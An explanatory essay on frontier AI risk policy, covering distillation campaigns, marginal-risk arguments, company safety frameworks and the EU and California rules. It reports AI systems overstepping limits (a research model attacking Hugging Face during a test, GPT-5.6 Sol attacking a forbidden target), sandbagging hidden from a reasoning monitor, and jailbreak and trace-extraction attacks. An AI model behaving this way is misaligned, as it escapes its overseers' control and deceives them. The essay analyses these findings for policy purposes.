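Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous abilities openly, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Both could be right about different defenders. A technology company with good engineers may fix a flaw the day it finds it, while a hospital may run old equipment that nobody can update without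 interrupting care.

Defenders don't always need the weights to be public. Anthropic's partners used the restricted Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and Z.ai offers to scan open-source projects for bugs as a service. The case for publishing the weights is stronger for organisations that can't send confidential code or evidence to an outside company, and for those that no developer would think to include among its trusted partners.

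## Replication by a rival

Even a developer that keeps its weights private and secure can't stop another company from building a model with the same abilities. The rival's success doesn't change what the original model can do, so it is hard to say how much it should affect whether the original counts as dangerous.

Rivals often reach the same result independently. They read the same papers, hire from the same small group of researchers and run into the same problems, so several teams may find a solution at about the same time. Leading developers publish less than they used to. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. This secrecy slows rivals down, but methods still spread through leaks and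 staff who change employers. Rivals also learn from a product launch alone that the ability is achievable.

### Cheaper training

Pilz and colleagues are mainly concerned with the falling cost of training. They define *compute efficiency* as the relation between what a developer spends on computing power for training and how well the resulting model performs:

performance = f(g(*i*))

Here *i* is spending in dollars, *g* gives the amount of computation it buys, and *f* gives the performance a developer gets from that computation. Better chips improve *g* and better algorithms improve *f*. Either way, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can afford it (the *access effect*). A given budget also buys better performance (the *performance effect*).

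Training costs can fall quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. If both rates applied to a language model that costs $1 billion to train today, the cost of matching it would halve every six and a half months, falling to about $79 million after two years and $6 million after four. This is only an illustration, because the rates are old and one of them comes from image recognition, not language models.

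The biggest spenders benefit from the same improvements as their rivals, so they tend to reach each new ability first, including the dangerous ones. Rivals can later reach the same level while the leaders stay ahead. Leaders have also widened the gap by spending more each year and keeping their best methods to themselves. The gap narrows if performance approaches a ceiling, where extra spending adds little.

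But if models become dangerous at some fixed level of ability, each follower's model becomes dangerous when it reaches that level, however far ahead the leader is by then. The lead helps only if somebody uses it for defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their stronger models to find software flaws before weaker models exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one helped to design.

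The argument also applies to misalignment. Suppose a leading developer correctly concludes that nobody could control a certain kind of model, and decides not to deploy it. As training gets cheaper, more developers will be able to build one, and eventually one of them may be less careful. Rivals may catch up sooner if the leader is putting its effort into safety instead of new abilities.

### Distillation through a public service

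A follower can avoid some of the cost of developing its own model through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. If the follower can also get the stronger model's *reasoning trace*, the written working that leads to an answer, its own model can learn the steps as well as the result. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts, with the grades used as rewards in training. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used Claude in roughly this way.

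In February 2026, Anthropic described three campaigns against Claude, by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million exchanges. According to eSecurity Planet, the three together made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. That averages fewer than 700 per account, so a single account needn't have looked unusual. Anthropic says the traffic as a whole did look unusual, and that it attributed each campaign to a specific laboratory "with high confidence", partly by matching IP addresses. When it banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

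Google has also reported distillation attacks. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* describes one campaign that sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests.

OpenAI reported a different technique on 30 September 2026 in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The company says that somebody had been extracting its models' reasoning traces, which it normally hides from users, since at least the first week of July. The operators got the hidden reasoning out by manipulating their exchanges with the models, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI but offered no hard evidence.

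The American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI go further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They say that distillation is the core of six Chinese companies' strategy, Z.ai's included, and that the Chinese government probably knows. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, presents distillation as a way for Chinese developers to make up for the computing power that US export controls deny them.

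The accusers have commercial or political reasons to make these claims, and outsiders can't check most of the attributions. But several companies have described similar campaigns, so large-scale distillation is very probably happening. It is far less clear how much distillation speeds up the followers. Computer Weekly quotes Anthropic as saying that competitors can acquire abilities "in a fraction of the time" that independent development would take, and the agencies say development times are "significantly shorter", but neither statement includes an estimate of how many months a follower saves.

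OpenAI tested part of the mechanism by training smaller models on coding and defensive security work. O'Shei (2026) summarises the experiment in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Models trained on exact reasoning traces did better than those trained on summaries. This suggests that hiding the traces slows rivals down, though they can still learn from the final answers.

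OpenAI also reports that attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. This was OpenAI's own test, and real attackers may find other methods. At 0.2%, a million attempts would still extract 2,000 reasoning traces. O'Shei objects that customers need the traces too, because they are often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Hiding them to make the model harder to copy therefore also makes it harder for users to supervise.

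Through distillation, ordinary-looking use of a public service can help create a dangerous model elsewhere. An assessor who judges a model by its planned deployment should therefore count this among the deployment's risks, even though the harm would come from someone else's model. Restricting access to vetted customers reduces the risk by making it harder for a rival to query the model and distil it.

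### How many months the followers trail

The usual way to measure a follower's lag is to take the score of its new model and look up when a leading model first reached that score. Barry estimated a lag of six to seven months for open models on cybersecurity.

Exploit tests on Chrome's JavaScript engine give a rough check of how far behind an open model is. GLM-5.3, an open model released in late August, did about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected partners in April, so it was four to five months behind on this test. By September, Mythos 5.1 was succeeding more than four times as often as GLM-5.3 on what appears to be the same test, so a follower can be only a few months behind and still be much weaker than the current leader.

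The result depends a lot on which open model one chooses. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, completed none of the exploit tasks in its government tests. Anyone measuring the lag then would have known only that open models hadn't reached Mythos Preview's level after three months, but a single strong release in August changed the result.

Release dates are also a poor guide to when a developer had a model. Anthropic had Mythos Preview before April, so its lead over an open equivalent was longer than four to five months. A closed rival may have had an equivalent much sooner without telling anyone. OpenAI, for example, never meant to release the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in. The time until *some* rival has an equivalent can therefore be much shorter than the time until an unrestricted one is available, and whether that rival guards its model well matters for the world's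 safety.

All these figures are for cybersecurity, and followers may be closer or further behind in biology. The figures could also understate the lag if distilled models match the leader's scores on familiar tests but do less well on unfamiliar work.

### Whether a rival makes one's own model dangerous

Suppose a developer keeps its model well guarded and a rival then publishes an equivalent. The world has become more dangerous, but a thief now has less reason to steal the first model, because the rival's is free. If anything, the harm that theft would add has gone down. So it would be odd to say that the rival's release made the guarded model dangerous. It is easier to see what has changed if we separate three claims that a developer might make:

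- My model is dangerous.
- Building my model brings a dangerous rival sooner.
- A dangerous model will exist whatever I do.

Whether the model is dangerous depends on what people could do with it, so evaluators can apply the worst-use test without forecasting what competitors will do. A rival's release affects the result only indirectly, for instance if it prompts better defences.

A developer can be causally responsible for hastening a rival's dangerous model even if its own copy never does any harm, because rivals can distil that copy, learn from it that the ability is possible, or raise money to catch up. Delay has value even when the danger is coming anyway. If an unrestricted model carries a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each month (an invented figure), bringing it forward by four months adds about 2 percentage points of risk.

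A developer that says the danger will come regardless of what it does may be right in the long run, since training costs are falling. But this claim is in tension with complaints about distillation. Anthropic argues that the progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. If that is right, American developers could delay the danger from those laboratories by holding back. Anthropic could reply that rivals would have distilled OpenAI's or Google's models instead, which is probably true, but OpenAI and Google could say the same about Anthropic. The companies may therefore be able to avoid together a danger that none of them could avoid alone.

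### Marginal risk as a reason to go ahead

Narayanan and Kapoor used marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already possible, to judge models in context. In 2024 Kapoor and a larger group of researchers applied the idea to open models. They asked how much risk publishing the weights adds beyond the risk from closed models and older technology such as web search. This is a sensible question about a single release.

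AI companies have since used marginal risk in a different way, to decide how careful they need to be when a competitor is careless. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the case where another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements in that area, on three conditions:

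1. It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

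There is a reasonable case for the clause. If anyone can download an unrestricted model that explains how to make a weapon, a filter that blocks the same explanation in ChatGPT mainly inconveniences chemists. But staying more protective than a careless rival may require very little, since an open model has almost no safeguards once somebody has retrained it. Most of the protection therefore comes from the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met.

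The clause changes the safeguards OpenAI requires but not whether a model counts as dangerous. For biology, the framework compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release in 2026 doesn't change the baseline. This is good because a baseline that moved with every release would allow abilities to grow enormously through steps that each looked small.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has a procedure for marginal-risk arguments, which it defines as arguments that the company's risks are relatively lower in light of those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and goes ahead partly for this reason, it has to explain in its public risk report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected the decision. It also has to set out the benefits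 of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve these reports. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve them. The policy also says that Anthropic will acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk.

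Anthropic has also made commitments that depend on its competitors. They concern what it calls "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate its own research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or is about to, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
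| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Delay as needed to match or exceed their protections |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Both commitments to delay stop applying if even one careless competitor is close to the frontier, because Anthropic then no longer has a clear lead and can't say that every competitor has contained the risk. Anthropic says in the policy that it would still strongly consider pausing in such cases, but it doesn't promise to. People would most want to know what a cautious company will do in this situation.

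### Ten developers who each cite the other nine

Marginal-risk arguments can go wrong when everybody uses them. Ten developers deciding whether to run a dangerous model might each point out that the other nine will go ahead regardless. The result depends on how their risks combine.

In one version, each of ten models has a separate 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, so with all ten running, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. In the other version, the models are interchangeable and an attacker needs only one of them, so the chance of catastrophe is 10% whether there is one model or ten.

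| | Risk with ten models | Risk with nine | Risk with none | What each developer adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate risks | 9.56% | 8.65% | 0% | 0.91 points |
| Interchangeable models | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0 points |

When the risks are separate, each developer adds less than one percentage point to a risk that is already above 8%. But these contributions add up to nearly the whole risk, so a developer that reports its own figure accurately hides little. It makes a mistake only if it treats its small share as acceptable because other developers contribute the rest.

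When the models are interchangeable, each of the ten developers can prove that its own model adds no risk, even though together they have created a 10% chance of catastrophe. Each proof assumes that the other nine will go ahead. That assumption is reasonable for one company making its own decision, but a government that can stop all ten has no reason to make it. The first developer to reach this level could not have made the argument, because it was responsible for the whole risk until a second one caught up.

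OpenAI's conditions don't fully solve this. If the models are interchangeable, each of the ten could weaken its safeguards without increasing the overall risk, as long as the other nine had already done so. The conditions require them to remain more protective than the careless developer, but they could all end up only slightly more protective.

Anthropic's procedure wouldn't stop the ten from going ahead either, but it would make each of them state publicly that the industry's risk was high and that competition was part of its reason for continuing. Ten such statements would be good evidence for a rule that binds everyone, though they would do little unless a government acted on them.

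### Karnofsky's defence and his critics

Anthropic had committed in an earlier policy to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, citing a collective action problem. It says that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

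Karnofsky argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that such policies were never meant to make one company stop alone. When he helped METR develop the idea in 2023, METR's proposal allowed for an escape clause under which a developer could continue if others were racing ahead, provided it told its staff, its board and governments that its scaling was no longer safe.

Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would alarm anyone into acting, because there may be a long period in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused at the start of such a period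 might seem to be raising a false alarm.

Karnofsky also doesn't accept that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would prefer that everybody slowed down. He thinks some developers not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, the ten developers can't solve their problem by each promising to stop if the others do, because some of them don't want to stop. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, but he doesn't think anyone can specify those circumstances well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

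Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, is the main critic in the replies. He says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that they dismissed people who warned the company might simply change the text. He compares this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then edits its privacy policy and shares them. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replies that he had been answering a narrower question, whether the policy stated when the company would pause, and that it did so clearly. He adds that the approach always depended on governments turning such policies into regulation, which he now considers extremely unlikely.

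Other commenters point out that Karnofsky had written about escape clauses for years. Habryka largely accepts this, but says the employees he spoke to never told him the commitment depended on what other companies did. Regardless of who misled whom, if people joined Anthropic or supported it because they expected it to stop at a certain point, the promise had effects that the later revision couldn't undo.

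Habryka concludes that promises to act once a model reaches some level of danger have failed, and people should instead campaign for immediate limits, such as caps on the computing power used in training. Karnofsky still thinks company policies can reduce risk, but agrees that voluntary policies alone can't keep it low. On either view, the ten developers need somebody with authority over all of them.

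Karnofsky's argument is a good reason for a company not to promise that it will always stop even if its competitors don't, but it is no reason to call the company's model safe. Anthropic's policy mostly avoids this confusion by requiring the company to report absolute risk as well. The harder problem is that Anthropic itself decides whether its competitors' risks are unavoidable, and it earns money if it decides they are. Approval by its board and trust provides some protection, but those bodies oversee only one of the ten developers.

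## What company policies and laws count as dangerous

Most company policies and laws use both tests in turn. In the Frontier Model Forum's two-stage process, for example, the first stage covers what a model can do without safeguards, and the second covers the risk that remains with them.

Each stage needs a threshold. One is a *capability threshold*, a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer must add stronger safeguards. The other is a limit on residual risk. If *A* is the model's ability without safeguards and *R* is the risk that remains with them, the rule is roughly:

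- If *A* reaches the capability threshold, the developer must add safeguards.
- If *R* is then below the acceptable limit, people may use the model.

Better filters lower *R* but not *A*, which avoids the circularity of judging a model by its planned deployment alone.

Two policies with this structure can still treat the same model differently, depending on what they include in *R*. If *R* covers only harm by customers and by the model itself, the second stage is the planned-deployment test. If *R* also covers harm by someone who steals the weights, the second stage includes part of the worst-use test.

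### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, includes theft explicitly. Anthropic lists four thresholds and recommends what any frontier developer should be able to argue after crossing each one:

| What the AI can do | What the developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights |
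| Stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | The same for well-resourced teams, who might also modify the weights |
| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, in a job where people rely on it heavily and give it sensitive access | The AI won't carry out such sabotage |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | The same as for new weapons, even for users backed by leading states; insiders can't cause a catastrophe either; and the AI is unlikely to cause one by itself |

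For weapons and automated research, a developer with excellent filters but poor security would fall short, because it is responsible for misuse by people who steal the model as well as by customers. For sabotage, theft isn't considered, and even the threshold depends on the deployment, since an AI crosses it only if people rely on it and give it access to something important. The same weights could be above the threshold inside an AI company, where the model might tamper with the training of its successor, and below it in a shop's customer service department.

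Anthropic gives no figure for "significantly more likely". If a well-funded team has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a new weapon and a stolen model would raise it to 2 in 1,000, the chance has doubled but is still small. Somebody has to decide whether the doubling matters more than the low overall chance. Anthropic's public risk reports have to include its reasoning on this, an estimate of the risk left after safeguards, and an account of whether the benefits justify that risk.

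The table has no row for cyberattacks, although cybersecurity is a main reason for the restrictions that separate Fable from Mythos. Anthropic restricts Mythos anyway, so the missing row doesn't mean that the company ignores the danger. But a model could become extremely good at hacking without crossing any of the four thresholds because of it. One possible reason for the omission is that Anthropic reserves the policy for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It may think that hacking is less severe than that, or that the rows on sabotage and automated research cover the worst cases.

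### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has separate thresholds for hacking. The April 2025 version, which OpenAI applied to its models in 2026, tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, *High* and *Critical*. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended systems. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent".

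OpenAI's High classification mostly governs deployment. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it must have security controls while developing the model. For self-improvement, High requires only security controls, so OpenAI would need them even if it had no customers.

Critical models also need safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", so the requirement applies whether or not a test counts as a deployment. This closes much of the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed, when a model that OpenAI never planned to release did harm during a test. For High models, the framework requires safeguards against misaligned hacking only for "large-scale internal deployment", which may not include tests.

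For all three kinds of ability, OpenAI's framework requires a halt to further development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards should be when it wrote the framework. The rule is strict until they are specified, and after that its strictness depends on how demanding they are.

The framework has OpenAI apply both tests in the usual order, first measuring "the full extent of model capabilities" and then judging how likely severe harm is in the context of deployment, given its safeguards. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" is the weak point. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard "super vague" and complains that it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. A company can follow a vague standard conscientiously, but if it doesn't, outsiders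 will struggle to show that.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) defines *critical capability levels* as those at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took measures to prevent it, so the first stage again leaves out safeguards. The levels cover weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, and AI research. The framework also describes a more tentative approach to models that might undermine human control.

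When a model reaches one of these levels, the company follows separate processes for security and deployment. The recommended protection for the weights is lowest for models that help with weapons or hacking and highest for models that could fully automate AI research. For deployment, staff write a safety case arguing that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and an internal governance body must accept it before general release. The 2025 version extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that are very good at AI research.

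Keeping security and deployment separate makes it easy to see that security measures address theft, while the safety case addresses use by customers. But neither process requires an estimate of the combined risk, so either risk could look acceptable on its own when the total isn't. Both routes can also produce modified copies, since a thief can retrain stolen weights and a customer may be able to retrain a model through the developer's service.

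### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical level in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion, the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. None of OpenAI's earlier models had been rated above High.

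OpenAI tightened isolation, encryption and monitoring, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements, before it was sure what the model could do. Capability thresholds ought to work this way. If a developer waits for proof that a model can break into hardened systems, the model may break into one before the developer acts.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule exactly. The rule required it to halt further development until it had specified Critical safeguards. OpenAI paused some of the work, including some training, and continued the rest under the new controls. That would comply if the controls it announced on 7 August already counted as the required specification. OpenAI's posts describe what it did for Astra, but they don't set out a general Critical standard to compare it with. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical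 capabilities* (2026), the company plans to revise the framework to cover training and deployment together.

On 1 September OpenAI stopped hedging and rated Astra Critical. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

1. Without human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every level of severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems".
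2. Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit known software flaws. The score isn't conclusive, because Astra may have seen some of the answers in training. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to gain access. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, with far less output, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

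Two longer experiments most closely match the wording of the threshold. Experts gave Astra a goal, source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, then supervised it without offering any ideas. In the first experiment, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts noticed that their copy lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the second, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

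The outside testing firm Irregular got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 problems in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest problems.

A strict reader could say that OpenAI showed only that Astra was close to the Critical threshold. One browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, and Irregular's result suggests that Astra did not meet the threshold. Different test setups may explain part of the disagreement, because Irregular tested Astra without public internet access, while OpenAI's experts let it use the web. OpenAI also regards all these scores as lower bounds, since better tools or further training might raise them.

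Rating Astra Critical was still the sensible choice. If it is really just below the threshold, the mistake delays OpenAI somewhat and annoys some customers. Rating it too low could leave too few safeguards on a model that breaks into hardened systems. The successful attacks on the browser and the operating system are hard to dismiss as marketing, even though a model too powerful to release normally is good publicity.

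### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after giving it the rating. OpenAI had to show that the safeguards were good enough against both a malicious user getting Astra to attack hardened systems and Astra doing something similar without being asked. The catastrophes OpenAI considered included a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar break-in to the financial system.

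OpenAI relied on several layers of defense against malicious users. Astra itself refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would give a persistent attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent tries. OpenAI measured these refusal rates without the outer filters, which block many of the remaining attempts and can lead to the attacker losing their account.

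Tests of the combined system were more encouraging. None of the older jailbreaks that OpenAI retried produced a successful attack on ExploitBench. Automated searches, one part of which used about 200,000 hours of chip time, found new jailbreaks that got the system to help with exploits, and OpenAI took measures against them. Four private testing firms, which could see which layer had blocked them, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI still expects that some universal jailbreaks exist, and aims to make finding one slow and expensive.

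The evidence on misalignment is less reassuring. OpenAI put a tempting but forbidden target next to very hard hacking tasks, to see whether a model would attack it as the agents had attacked Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But the monitors meant to catch misbehavior don't hold up Astra's work while they check it, so Astra could do damage before they stop it. For some kinds of request, they can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation.

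OpenAI also told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that reads its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to do this. Nothing suggests that Astra did so in the tests behind its rating, and a model that scores 100% isn't doing badly on purpose. The finding matters more for a later model that scores surprisingly low, because a capability threshold doesn't work if a model can deliberately score below it.

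The remaining safeguard was to restrict who could use the strongest abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would have them at first. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. The configuration makes an enormous difference to what Astra will do:

| Type of request | Completed by standard Astra | Completed with Daybreak Blue |
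|---|---|---|
| Writing an attack to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test a system's defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced hacking requests, so vetted defenders don't get full help with most of them either. OpenAI counts the theft of a defender's account among the threats, and requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

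### Whether the two verdicts fit together

OpenAI rated Astra Critical based on its ability, then decided to release it two days later based on the risk with safeguards in place. The two decisions are consistent, though OpenAI could be wrong about either.

The release verdict is narrower than it may seem, though, because neither of the two dangers is theft. The system card covers stolen weights in a short passage on security, which mentions access controls, limits on outgoing data, and measures to detect someone copying the weights. It doesn't specify which attackers these would stop, or estimate how likely theft is or how much harm it would cause.

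OpenAI can fairly answer that the weights existed before 3 September and would still have existed if it had refused to sell access. The risk of theft is a reason not to build or keep such a model, or to guard it better, but it has little bearing on whether to let customers use it. (Release may add a little to the risk by putting copies on more servers, and it makes distillation possible.) On this view, OpenAI was right to leave theft out of the release decision, and theft belonged in the decision to continue development in August.

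But OpenAI has published least about that decision. The full Safeguards Report behind the release is also internal, partly because details could help attackers, but the public summary is long and specific. OpenAI has published no comparable argument that Astra's weights were secure enough for a Critical model to exist. For a model with this rating, that argument would be more informative than more detail on jailbreaks.

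### The European Union: intended purpose and systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines risk differently depending on what it regulates. Its best-known rules apply to AI systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or running critical infrastructure. A provider has to assess the risks of using such a system for its *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider also has to consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use outside that purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

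The intended purpose, which the provider states in its own words, is close to the planned-deployment test. If this were the only test, a company could easily abuse it by writing narrow instructions and disclaiming every other use, so the company must also consider foreseeable misuse. For example, if a company sells software for ranking job applicants and instructs managers to check each decision, busy managers will predictably skip the check, and the company has to assess what happens when they do.

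The definition of foreseeable misuse could cover a thief's use, because people predictably steal valuable software. But it fits a customer who uses a product carelessly more naturally than a spy who copies it. It is broader than the worst-use test because it includes ordinary mistakes, but narrower because it may exclude attacks that are possible but hard to foresee.

The Act handles the most capable general-purpose models separately, and for these the law looks at ability first. A model has *systemic risk* if it has "high-impact capabilities", which means that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Meta's largest Llama-3 model, for instance, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so by the usual approximation its training took

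6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations

and it is over the line. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but no quantity of filters changes the calculation.

Once a model is in this class, its provider must assess and reduce the systemic risks from its development, release or use, and protect the model and the computers that hold it. The explanatory text at the front of the Act mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and lists the possibility of removing a model's guardrails among the factors that affect the risk.

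The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. It follows the two-stage pattern, in which signatories define tiers of risk by what models can do, then decide whether the risk is acceptable after accounting for safeguards and a margin for error. When testing a model, they must try about as hard to draw out its abilities as the relevant attackers realistically could. They must also name the attackers their security should withstand, and report serious security breaches, including stolen weights, within days.

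The rules on responsibility for modified copies are less satisfactory. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's computing power. For the Llama model, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ calculations, roughly a million times as many as the largest attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used. Almost anyone can strip a model's refusals with less computing power than that. Someone who does so and publishes the result will normally not have a provider's duties, which leaves the original developer to address the danger in advance, in its own assessment.

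The Act also mostly exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. Its rules on development cover a model that the developer means to sell, but the Act may not apply at all to a research model that nobody will ever sell, such as the one that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's Critical level is stricter than the Act on this point.

### California: development, storage, use and deployment

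California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers such a model in its definition of *catastrophic risk*. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any further training by its developer.

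"Storage" covers theft. If a criminal group steals a model's weights from a company's poorly protected server and uses them to make a weapon that kills people, the way the company stored the model contributed to the deaths, even if the company never deployed it. "Development" and "use" cover a model that escapes during a test or while its developer's staff are using it. "Deployment" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so an open release counts, and harm from a retrained copy can count too.

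The law's definition applies only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. The definition could therefore apply if Astra broke into a power grid by itself and people died, but the same attack would not meet the cyberattack condition if a criminal supervised every step, even though the victims would be just as badly off. A model can meet the weapons condition by helping a person.

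The size of the harm also varies a good deal between the rules:

| Rule | Harm it is mainly concerned with |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Threats to humanity's existence, or destabilisation of global systems |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage |
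| EU rules on systemic risk | No figure; significant effects on the European market, health, safety, rights or society that can spread widely |

An attack that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under California law but would fall below the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's framework. People can therefore disagree about whether a model is "catastrophically" dangerous even when they use the same test, attacker and evidence. The companies handle this by keeping separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal limits on computing power. Anthropic's policy also leaves the Californian definition to other documents.

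California's definition is broad, but SB 53 doesn't ban any model, however dangerous. Large developers have to publish a framework that explains their capability thresholds and how they apply safeguards, secure unreleased weights, and manage the risks of using models internally. They must also check whether the safeguards are adequate before deploying a model or using it extensively themselves. Developers choose their own thresholds, but the state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation, such as breaking their own published rules.

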